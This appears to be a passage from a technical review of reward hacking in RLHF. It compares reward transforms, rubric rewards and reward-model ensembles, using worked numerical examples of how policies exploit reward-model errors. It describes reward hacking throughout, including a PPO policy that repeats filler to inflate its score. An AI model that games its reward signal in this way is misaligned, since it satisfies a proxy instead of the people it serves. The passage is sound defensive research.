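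The same applies to PAR. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so near the reference PAR acts like the raw score with a KL coefficient at least four times as large. Two points above the reference, the factor is about 9.5. All nine rewards in the table were run with the same coefficient, so the results don't separate the effect of a transform's shape from that of a stronger penalty. Separating them would require runs at several coefficients, compared at equal KL divergence.

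### The log-sigmoid's weaker result

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid, compared policies at equal divergence and found that theirs beat the raw score throughout. The new result also favours the log-sigmoid over the raw score. On AlpacaEval, with win rates adjusted for length, the log-sigmoid policy won 47.6% of the time against the starting model, and the raw-score policy almost never won. The log-sigmoid policy therefore failed to beat the starting model on that measure, though it won 53.8% of the time without the adjustment. Its MT-Bench score was close to that of min–max scaling.

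The KL coefficient is probably part of the reason. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used values between about 0.02 and 0.14 when training for helpfulness with the log-sigmoid, whereas the comparison used 0.005. The log-sigmoid is also steeper than PAR at the start of training. Its reference is the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores, so most early responses fall below it. One point below the reference, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.73, about three times PAR's maximum, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy less than it would under PAR.

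The critic may also have had a harder task with the log-sigmoid. This function has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still produce a large negative return, and even the loose variance bound does not apply. If the critic's accuracy matters as much as Fu and colleagues believe, this difference would favour PAR.

The experiments also differ in their models, data and judges. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues estimated the reference from 64 responses per prompt, smoothed across prompts, while Fu and colleagues used ten references for PAR and probably the same number for the log-sigmoid. An estimate of the 85th percentile from ten normally distributed scores is typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

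### Training without a critic

If PAR works mainly by protecting the critic, it should help less when there isn't one. Fu and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several responses to a prompt, here five, and computes each advantage as

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

They compared GRPO with PPO and with advantage actor–critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic. This time they used a dataset of helpful dialogues and started from four language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano judged the responses. To check such judgements, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from one PAR run. One preferred the policy's response 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano.

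Several runs that used a critic and the raw score failed in two stages. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's proxy reward first rose while its win rate fell. After about 2,600 steps, the proxy reward also collapsed, and the win rate dropped to zero. A policy that was only exploiting the reward model would have kept its high proxy reward, so the second stage looks like a breakdown of training. PAR prevented this breakdown. With A2C, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 0.40 when trained on the raw score, but stayed near 0.74 with PAR.

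PAR made less difference under GRPO. Both Gemma models were fairly stable with either reward, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose win rate with the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the proxy reward rose. With PAR, it ended near 0.62. Direct preference optimisation, which also has no critic, reached about 0.74 from the same starting model.

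Fu and colleagues take these results as evidence that critic stability is an important source of PAR's benefits. It isn't the only source, because the Llama policy hacked the reward without a critic and PAR still reduced the damage. Clip and mean–deviation scaling are also evidence against a purely critic-based explanation, since both normally keep the critic's targets on a moderate scale and both failed completely.

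GRPO also differs from PPO in dividing by the group's standard deviation, which could produce the same result. This division already limits the effect of an extreme reward. In a group of five, no advantage can exceed 2, even if one response scores a billion and the others 0. The division also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference. With raw scores, the best response has an advantage of 1.41. After the sigmoid, the five rewards differ by less than 0.01, but normalisation still gives the best response an advantage of 0.81. Both effects may make PAR less helpful under GRPO. Isolating the critic's role would require removing it without adding this normalisation.

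### What a ceiling discards

Any ceiling shrinks the difference in reward between good and excellent responses, which is harmless only if the reward model can't tell them apart anyway. Fu and colleagues found some evidence that it often can't. The reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has almost two-thirds of its maximum slope. PAR therefore still rewards higher scores that may not reflect a higher win rate.

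In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Haichuan Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for the reward r, bounded between 0 and B, that gives the highest average utility. They assume that the true utility of each response, r_U, is known, and that the policy is the exact KL-penalised optimum for whatever r the developer chooses. The best r gives B to every response with a utility above a threshold m and 0 to every response below it.

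The proof follows from the effect of a small change in the reward of one response y:

change in average utility per unit of reward = (1/β) · π(y) · (r_U(y) − E_π[r_U]).

Increasing a response's reward always raises the policy's average utility if the response is better than that average, and always lowers it if the response is worse. Better responses should therefore get a reward of B and worse ones a reward of 0, so the threshold m must equal the average utility that the resulting policy achieves. In the earlier clipping example, the best cap also equalled the mean true value, at 2.44.

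To find m for a prompt, Haichuan Wang and colleagues sample responses from the base policy and pick a trial threshold. They weight responses with rewards at or above the threshold by e^(B/β) and the others by 1, then adjust the threshold until it equals the weighted average reward.

The theorem's motivating example is a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on these values raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. However, lowering β to 1/3 with the original values would have the same effect.

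The threshold reward is the best one only when the reward's range is limited. For a given KL divergence, no policy has a higher average utility than one of the form π₀ · exp(r_U/β), with β chosen to match that divergence. For example, if utility follows a standard normal distribution, a threshold reward with B = 2 and β = 1 gives an average utility of 0.79 at a divergence of 0.47 nats, while training on utility itself gives 0.97 at the same divergence. The threshold reward does worse because it treats all responses above the threshold as equally good. Doing so has no benefit when r_U is accurate, and the theorem has no error term to show what the benefit would be when r_U is inaccurate.

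### The threshold against a plain cap

For their experiments, Haichuan Wang and colleagues replaced the jump at the threshold with a sigmoid, B · σ(α(r_U − m)), where α sets its steepness. They used it to steer language models during generation, without further training. The two methods they used add a reward term to the log-probability of each candidate for the next token. In ARGS, the reward model scores the text so far plus the candidate. In controlled decoding, a separate network predicts the finished response's score.

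The table shows the average reward-model score for Qwen3-8B on prompts from Reddit. Without steering, it was 2.95.

| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Score capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Soft threshold at the average of the samples | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Soft threshold at the estimated optimum | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Haichuan Wang and colleagues conclude that a plain cap erases the distinctions between the best responses, but their own hard threshold erases them too, and their soft one nearly does. With B = 10 and α = 2, the values they used here for controlled decoding, the soft threshold gives 9.8 to a response 2 points above the threshold and 9.997 to one 4 points above. It differs from a cap more in its steepness. At the threshold, reward rises by 5 points per point of raw score, compared with 1 below a cap. This difference doesn't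 affect a comparison of the last two rows, which use the same curve and differ only in the position of the threshold. Moving the threshold to the estimated optimum adds 0.10 and 0.19.

The experiment also gave the cap little chance to help, because Haichuan Wang and colleagues chose the reward strength, 1/β, that worked best for the unshaped score before reward hacking set in. They measured success with the same reward model that guided the steering, so a response that exploited its errors would have counted as an improvement. GPT-4 did compare the soft threshold with the unshaped score and two kinds of rescaling. The soft threshold won or tied about two-thirds of the time, but these comparisons left out the cap.

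Caps did better in a separate test in the same paper. As Haichuan Wang and colleagues increased the reward strength in ARGS, the unshaped score kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the responses as good as or better than unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at 5 or 2 lowered the proxy score but raised GPT-4's ratings. With the cap at 2, they saw no reward hacking even at the higher strengths. Together, the two tests suggest that a cap does some harm under mild optimisation but is worth using under strong optimisation.

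### Errors among the best responses

Junkai Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the ranking of the best responses matters more than anything else about a reward model. Their theorem assumes that the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The proxy reward is a fixed function f of the true reward and has the same uniform distribution. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on β, and its average true reward is

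∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β · (e^(1/β) − 1)],

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy reward u. The exponential gives high proxy rewards most of the weight.

With β = 0.1, a perfect proxy gives an average true reward of 0.900 at a divergence of 1.3 nats. Reversing the ranking of the worse half of responses lowers the average only to 0.898, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.595. The optimal policy almost never gives a response from the worse half, so mistakes there have little effect on the average reward.

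The same model shows when a cap is worthwhile. Suppose β goes to zero, so that the policy gives only the responses with the highest proxy reward. Without a cap, the average true reward is 1 if the proxy is perfect and 0.90 if it ranks the best 10% of responses in reverse order. A cap that gives those responses equal proxy reward makes the average 0.95. The cap therefore lowers the average true reward by 0.05 when the proxy ranks the top responses correctly and raises it by 0.05 when the ranking is reversed.

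Junkai Zhang and colleagues try to correct the ranking. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 then compares two strong responses and adds criteria that distinguish them. In one medical case, two good answers tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

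They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on these rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared the results with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. On medical prompts, the original rubrics led to a win rate of 21.7%. Refining them with one pair of responses from a weaker model raised it to 22.4%, with one pair from a stronger model to 26.5%, and with four pairs from a varied set of strong models to 34.4%. The last set of rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of comparisons between high-quality responses, up from 40.3%. (Ties count as errors, so these figures can fall below 50%.)

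Rubric rewards always lie between 0 and 1, yet the policies trained on the original rubrics improved early and then declined rapidly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came much later. Limiting the reward was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation here. The errors were already small, but they persisted and affected the responses the policy was learning to produce.

### Sensitivity to one extreme score

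None of these experiments controlled the tail of the reward model's errors. Fu and colleagues used the errors their reward model happened to make and didn't measure their distribution. In Junkai Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the "tail" consists of the best responses, and the uniform distribution rules out extreme scores. The proxy is also a function of true reward, so it can't overrate one mediocre response while scoring another of equal quality correctly. Haichuan Wang and colleagues added noise to the reward, but it was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and so light-tailed. The average score fell from 3.33 to 3.31 in one setting and stayed at 3.40 in the other.

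The formulas suggest that the methods would differ much more under heavy-tailed errors. Suppose nine sampled responses score between 0 and 2 and a tenth scores 1,000 by mistake. Min–max scaling gives the mistaken response a reward of 1 and the other nine rewards between 0 and 0.002. Haichuan Wang and colleagues suspect that a milder form of this made min–max scaling inconsistent in their experiments. The mistaken score would also raise their own threshold, which depends on a weighted average of the samples. With B = 2 and β = 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 860, and the nine ordinary responses would get almost no reward.

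PAR is more robust because each reference affects the reward separately. If the mistaken response is one of ten references, it lowers the reward of any other response by at most 0.1. If the policy produces the mistaken response, that response earns at most 1, compared with 0.88 for a response 2 points above the references. But a KL coefficient of 0.005 turns even that small difference into a factor of about 20 billion in the optimal policy, compared with 3.3 for a coefficient of 0.1. In Fu and colleagues' setting, PAR could therefore delay exploitation of such an error but would not prevent it if training continued long enough to approach the optimum.

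## Reward-model ensembles that penalise disagreement

Neither a cap nor rescoring can separate an excellent response from one that a reward model persistently overrates, but a separately trained model may not overrate the same response. If the first model scores it at 50 and the second scores it at 1, at least one of them is wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same task and tested three ways of combining their scores.

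### Three combination rules

Let R₁ to R_K be the scores that K reward models give to one response. The three rules are

- **mean:** R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_K)/K,
- **worst-case optimisation:** the minimum of R₁, …, R_K,
- **uncertainty-weighted optimisation:** R̄ − λ · (1/K) · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)².

The last rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, so a response on which the models disagree needs a higher mean to earn the same reward. Coste and colleagues call only the minimum and the variance penalty conservative, because one model that overrates a response still raises the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects all three rules through a single formula, described in the next section.

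Taking the minimum requires no tuning, but the variance penalty needs a λ suited to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so with the same λ the penalty becomes twice as large relative to the mean.

The minimum and the variance penalty also work only if the models' arbitrary constants for each prompt are similar. Models trained from the same starting point on the same data probably meet this condition, but scores from models of different families would need centring first.

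### The experiment

Coste and colleagues adapted the set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton to openly available models. In place of human judgement they used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for instruction-following models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model. The proxy reward models, also built from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

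The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model scored them to produce a preference label. The researchers also made a second version of this dataset with 25% of the labels reversed, because human labellers disagree about that often. They trained five reward models for each ensemble on the same data and settings, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

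They then optimised against each combined score with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with PPO for 3,000 steps. Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence, and took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts.

With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were correct and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong (the abstract gives "up to 70%"). These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero of a score fitted to comparisons is arbitrary, but win rates don't depend on it. With noisy labels, the ensemble chose a response with a higher gold score than the single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty with λ = 0.5.

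The mean therefore provided nearly all of the benefit at this level of optimisation, although with noisy labels it led to overoptimisation and the other two rules did not. With correct labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation difficult to observe under best-of-n. The 30% gain in that case probably reflects the greater accuracy of five models over one more than any protection against reward hacking.

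PPO optimised much harder and showed clearer differences between the rules. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was significantly lower. The conservative rules thus allowed a KL penalty weak enough to let the policy improve. When the researchers extended the noisy-label runs to 10,000 steps with the small penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

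The advantage over the mean under PPO also appears in the win rates for the smallest and largest reward models, all trained with noisy labels. The win rate is how often an ensemble beat a single reward model according to the gold model.

| Reward model size | Optimisation | Mean (%) | Variance penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
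| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The PPO figures vary across the single models used for comparison, with standard deviations of more than 3 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the penalty beat the mean in every row, and ensembles helped even when the reward model was almost as large as the policy.

Measurements of disagreement during training support the intended explanation. When PPO optimised the mean of the five scores, their variance rose by a factor of almost 3 with correct labels and about 2.5 with noisy ones. The policy was moving towards responses that some models rated much higher than others did. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20%.

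The five models also differed in how easily a policy could exploit them, and validation loss did not predict these differences. In one set, policies did not overoptimise the model with the highest loss but did overoptimise some with lower losses. A developer therefore could not have replaced the ensemble with the model that had the lowest validation loss.

Coste and colleagues found a noticeable performance gap between ensembles of three and four members but little difference between four and five. A wide range of λ values worked, which matters because they chose λ and the KL coefficient using gold scores, which a developer would not have.

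The sample answers show the kind of flaw that the ensembles removed. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport is a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a varied and well-organised answer, but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A disagreement penalty has no effect on a false statement that every reward model scores highly, so errors common to all members need separate treatment.

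### Why label noise is a mild test

Label noise is light-tailed, even when a quarter of the labels are reversed. Random reversals also tend to narrow the gaps between the reward model's scores. If the better response wins 75% of the recorded comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when that response scores log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points, higher than the other. With correct labels, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. A model can still learn wide gaps from noisy data if it memorises individual labels.

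The noise did increase disagreement among the five models, whose variance started much higher than with correct labels, even though all five had trained on the same reversed labels. Ensembles had more to gain in that setting because each model had fitted the noise somewhat differently. Coste and colleagues also found similar benefits with 35% noise, but this is more of the same kind of error. They did not plant extreme scores in any reward model or measure the tails of the errors that arose, so we have to work out the rules' effect on a heavy tail from the formulas.

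### One extreme score among five

Suppose five reward models score a bad response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50. The mean is 10.8, so averaging ranks it above a response that all five score 10. The median and the minimum are both 1.

The sample variance is 480.2 and the standard deviation is 21.9. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives −11.1, and subtracting 0.1 times the variance gives −37.2. The second result would be −27.6 if the variance were calculated by dividing by K, as Coste and colleagues do, instead of K − 1. Both penalties lower the response's score far below the 1 that four of the models gave it.

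The next table shows what happens when more of the models share the error and give the response 50.

| Models scoring 50 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 1 standard deviation | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 1 | 1 | −11.1 | −37.2 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 1 | 1 | −6.2 | −51.4 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 50 | 1 | 3.6 | −41.6 |
| 4 | 40.2 | 50 | 1 | 18.3 | −7.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

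When three of the five models overestimate the reward, subtracting one standard deviation no longer cancels the error. Taking the minimum or penalising the variance still works unless all five models share the overestimate.

For the general case, let K models agree that a response deserves a score of v, except that j of them add the same error M > 0. The mean becomes v + jM/K, and the sample variance is

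j(K − j)M² / [K(K − 1)].

The minimum stays at v unless j = K. Under the standard-deviation rule, the error raises the combined score if

j/K > √( j(K − j) / [K(K − 1)] ).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives j > K²/(2K − 1). For five models the threshold is 2.78, so three models sharing the error are enough. The condition does not depend on M because the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to it. If the rule fails for a shared error of 10, it also fails for one of a billion, and the damage is 100 million times as great.

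A larger coefficient raises the threshold. If the rule subtracts two standard deviations, one accurate model out of five is enough to block the error. In the row with four scores of 50, the result would be −3.6 instead of 18.3.

With the variance penalty, the size of the error matters. The change in the combined score is

(j/K) · M · [1 − λM(K − j)/(K − 1)].

The bracket turns negative once M exceeds (K − 1)/[λ(K − j)]. With λ = 0.1 and five models, this threshold is 10 if one model is wrong and 40 if four are. A large enough error therefore lowers the reward unless all the models share it, because the penalty grows with the square of M while the mean grows only in proportion to M.

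Smaller errors can still raise the combined score. In the same example, an error in a single model raises the score most when its size is 5, and the gain is 0.5. If four models share the error, the gain is largest at a size of 20, where it reaches 8. Training would therefore favour moderate overestimates over the most extreme ones. Even a gain of 0.5 matters if training approaches the optimum, because with a KL coefficient of 0.01 it would multiply a response's relative probability by e⁵⁰ there. The 10,000-step runs were stable, which suggests that PPO stayed well short of the optimum.

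### Averaging heavy tails and taking their minimum

These examples fix in advance which models are wrong. Suppose instead that each model has a persistent error on a response, independent of the other models' errors, that exceeds x with probability 1/x².

A single model then has an error above 100 on one response in 10,000. The average of five errors exceeds 100 only if their sum exceeds 500, and this is most likely to happen when one error exceeds 500 by itself. The probability is about 5/500², or one in 50,000. Averaging five models therefore makes extreme errors only five times rarer and doesn't change the shape of the tail.

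The minimum exceeds 100 only if all five errors do, which has a probability of one in 10²⁰ if the errors are independent. The tail then falls as 1/x¹⁰. It is still heavy in the strict sense, so the theorem by Kwa and colleagues on KL penalties still applies in principle, but no realistic search would find a response with an error above 100. Without independence, the improvement can be much smaller. If one response in a million contains something that makes all five models score it too highly, the minimum will also be too high for at least one response in a million.

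### What the penalties cost

A rule that penalises disagreement also rejects good responses when one model's score is far off. The table shows two responses that deserve a 5, one that a single model overrates and one that a single model underrates.

| Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 1 standard deviation | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 50 | 14 | 5 | 5 | −6.1 | −26.5 |
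| 5, 5, 5, 5, −45 | −5 | 5 | −45 | −27.4 | −55 |

Both penalties rank these responses below a mediocre one that every model scores at 1. The overestimate in the first row would raise the response's score under the mean, but it lowers the score under either penalty. The minimum is robust to overestimates by a minority of the models and vulnerable only to underestimates.

That vulnerability grows with the size of the ensemble. If each model scores 1% of good responses far too low, independently of the others, taking the minimum gives far too low a score to 4.9% of good responses with five models and 18% with 20. As with the log-sigmoid, the harm is greatest when the underestimates affect a whole class of good responses. With the minimum, low scores from one model are enough to discourage the whole class.

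The median avoids this problem and gives 5 in both rows. With an odd number of models, it also withstands shared overestimates from any minority of them, the same limit as the standard-deviation rule with a coefficient of 1. But it ignores moderate disagreement, which in the PPO runs was a useful sign that the policy was producing unfamiliar outputs. Coste and colleagues did not test the median.

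Clipping the individual scores before combining them would also reduce the penalty. If every score must lie between −5 and 5, the first row becomes five equal scores and incurs no penalty. But the bad response scored 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50 then becomes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the variance rule gives it 1.5 instead of −37.2. The error now raises the response's score by half a point instead of lowering it sharply.

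### Cheaper ensembles from low-rank updates

Five reward models take five times the memory of one, and all of them have to score every response during training. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced the memory by building all five members on one frozen language model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

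W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Each ensemble member has its own A and B. In all, Zhai and colleagues trained 4.53% of the parameters of a 350-million-parameter reward model and 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter one.

Members that share almost all of their weights tend to agree, so their disagreement is a poor warning of error. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that encourages the members' corrections to differ. The term stacks the five A matrices into one matrix, whose rank is r if the five are identical and 5r if they are all linearly independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the term uses the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values.

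The reward was the ensemble members' average score minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Zhai and colleagues also added back a multiple of the average standard deviation seen so far, which keeps rewards on a steady scale without changing which response ranks higher. Because the penalty uses the standard deviation rather than the variance, a large error would still raise the reward if enough members shared it. The number needed depends on the penalty's coefficient.

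For summarisation, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and evaluated it with a 6-billion-parameter gold model that had also supplied the preference labels. Optimising the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to significant overoptimisation, but adding the penalty eliminated it across four random seeds. The penalty lowered the proxy score and raised the gold score, as expected if it had removed reward that came from errors.

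Without the diversity term, disagreement rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats, which made good responses hard to distinguish from those of overoptimised policies at 50 to 100 nats. With the term, disagreement grew more gradually throughout training. The method again achieved higher gold scores than ordinary training with one fully fine-tuned reward model on a second task, helpful dialogue, where the policy and the reward model were both Llama 2 7B. The gold model for that task had only 3 billion parameters, though it was trained on more data than the reward models.

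Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that computing the nuclear norm slows training and that the penalty can be too heavy on good responses close to the training data. A design that needs even less compute puts several output layers on one shared network. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison of the two designs found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking.

### Later tests

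Coste and colleagues called for replications with larger language models and other datasets. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their full comparison at a much larger scale, but three have tested parts of it.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest on language model size, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. However, its reward models are only small networks or decision trees fitted to Gemma 2B's numerical summary of each response. Fitting them takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The case study covers label error rates from about 5% to 45% and combines ten models, but only by averaging, so it provides no evidence about the minimum or the variance penalty.

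Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles still help when developers keep collecting new preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this with smaller models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote new responses, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. The ensemble consisted of the reward models from all rounds so far, so its members were trained on different data.

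With 70-million-parameter reward models, the ensemble mean was not significantly better than the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they approached the most reliable method, training one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds. A developer who can keep collecting labels may therefore gain as much from pooling the data as from combining the models.

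Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the rules on mathematical problems with checkable answers. Five existing reward models chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. The mean picked a correct solution for 12 problems, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. The mean and the conservative rules differed by only one problem, but the test had little power to detect a larger difference, because the 360-million-parameter language model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right. Averaged over all possible panels, five models chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than one, and overstated the quality of their choices less.

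This agrees with Coste and colleagues' best-of-n results, in which averaging also brought most of the gain. Their evidence for doing more than averaging comes mainly from PPO. Among these studies, the largest PPO test of a disagreement penalty is Zhai and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

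## One formula behind the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical preprint from June 2026 by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, derives three seemingly unrelated rules for combining an ensemble's scores, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, from a single formula. The paper includes no experiments on language models, so the evidence for these rules still comes from earlier studies. The formula makes it easier to see what each rule assumes about the scores and how an extreme score affects it.

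### An adversary that pays for pessimism

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score. Hahami and colleagues replace the score with a probability distribution p(r) over the rewards the response might deserve. For an ensemble of K models, p can give each model's score a probability of 1/K. Training still needs one number per response, which they call the effective reward.

To find it, they imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q and pays for the change:

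effective reward = the minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The adversary chooses Q to lower the average reward, but the second term penalises Q for differing from p. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two coefficients could differ.

To solve the problem, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C. The adversary's total then equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C. As in the derivation of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the best choice is the one that makes the divergence zero. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and

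effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

In finance, this formula is the entropic risk measure.

Hahami and colleagues give an example with ten reward models, in which eight score a suspect response high and two score it low. The table uses 4 for the high scores and 0 for the low ones, so the mean is 3.2.

| β | Adversary's probability for the low score | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
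|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.40 | −2.49 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.02 | −139 |

When β is large, the penalty for changing p keeps the adversary from changing it much, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. The effective reward is at most β log K above the minimum, because the average of the exponentials is at least 1/K times the lowest score's exponential. For five models this margin is about 1.6β, so with the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the exact formula is practically the same as taking the minimum.

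The last column of the table is the variance penalty. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This is the rule of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the formula is only an approximation, and at small β it can give a value below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over those scores could justify such a value.

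Setting λ = 1/(2β) keeps the variance penalty in proportion to the scores. If the scores and β both double, so does the penalty. But this λ is far from the values that worked in practice. A KL coefficient of 0.01 implies λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues controlled disagreement during PPO with λ = 0.1. That value corresponds to an adversary whose β is 5, or 500 times the policy's. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for variance that doesn't match the real uncertainty. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so the formula gives no default λ for it.

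### A bonus for uncertainty

The formula also has an optimistic counterpart,

β log E_p[exp(r/β)],

which for a normal p equals μ + σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues derive it by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response succeeds, after shifting the scale so that the highest possible reward is 0. If r is uncertain, the probability of success is the average E_p[exp(r/β)]. By Bayes' rule, successful responses then follow the distribution π₀ · E_p[exp(r/β)], up to a constant, and a KL-penalised policy matches that distribution if its reward is the optimistic one. The log-sigmoid transform comes from similar reasoning about the probability that a response is good.

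Training on a single reward model with score rᵢ would multiply a response's probability by a weight wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β). The optimistic version multiplies it by the arithmetic mean of these weights, the pessimistic version by their harmonic mean, and the plain average of the scores by their geometric mean. For two models with scores of 1 and 3 and β = 1, the weights are 2.7 and 20.1. Their arithmetic mean is 11.4, their harmonic mean 4.8 and their geometric mean 7.4, which correspond to rewards of 2.4, 1.6 and 2.

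The largest score dominates the optimistic reward. If five models score a response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50, the optimistic reward at β = 1 is 48.4, so one faulty model almost entirely determines the result. This makes the optimistic version unsuitable as a defence against reward hacking.

### What each rule assumes about the distribution

Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first two are the mean μ and the variance σ². The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the upper tail is the longer one. The fourth is κ₄ = E[(r − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, which is zero for a normal distribution and usually positive when extreme values are more common. Expanding the pessimistic formula gives

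μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

In the optimistic version, every term has a plus sign.

Averaging the scores keeps only the first term, which is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread of the scores. The variance penalty keeps two terms and so assumes p is close to normal. The minimum uses only the lowest value of p, which suits a reward model that could be wrong by any amount.

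Hahami and colleagues take the success of variance penalties as a sign that real ensembles have fairly symmetric scores with a single peak. This inference is weak because a small penalty could help whenever the models disagree more about bad responses than good ones, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

### One huge overestimate

Hahami and colleagues don't examine an ensemble with one enormous error, so the following results are calculations from their formula. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50 with β = 1, the exact effective reward is

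−log[(4e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵⁰)/5] = 1.22.

The normal approximation gives 10.8 − 480.2/2 = −229.3. (Dividing by K instead of K − 1 in the variance gives −181.3.)

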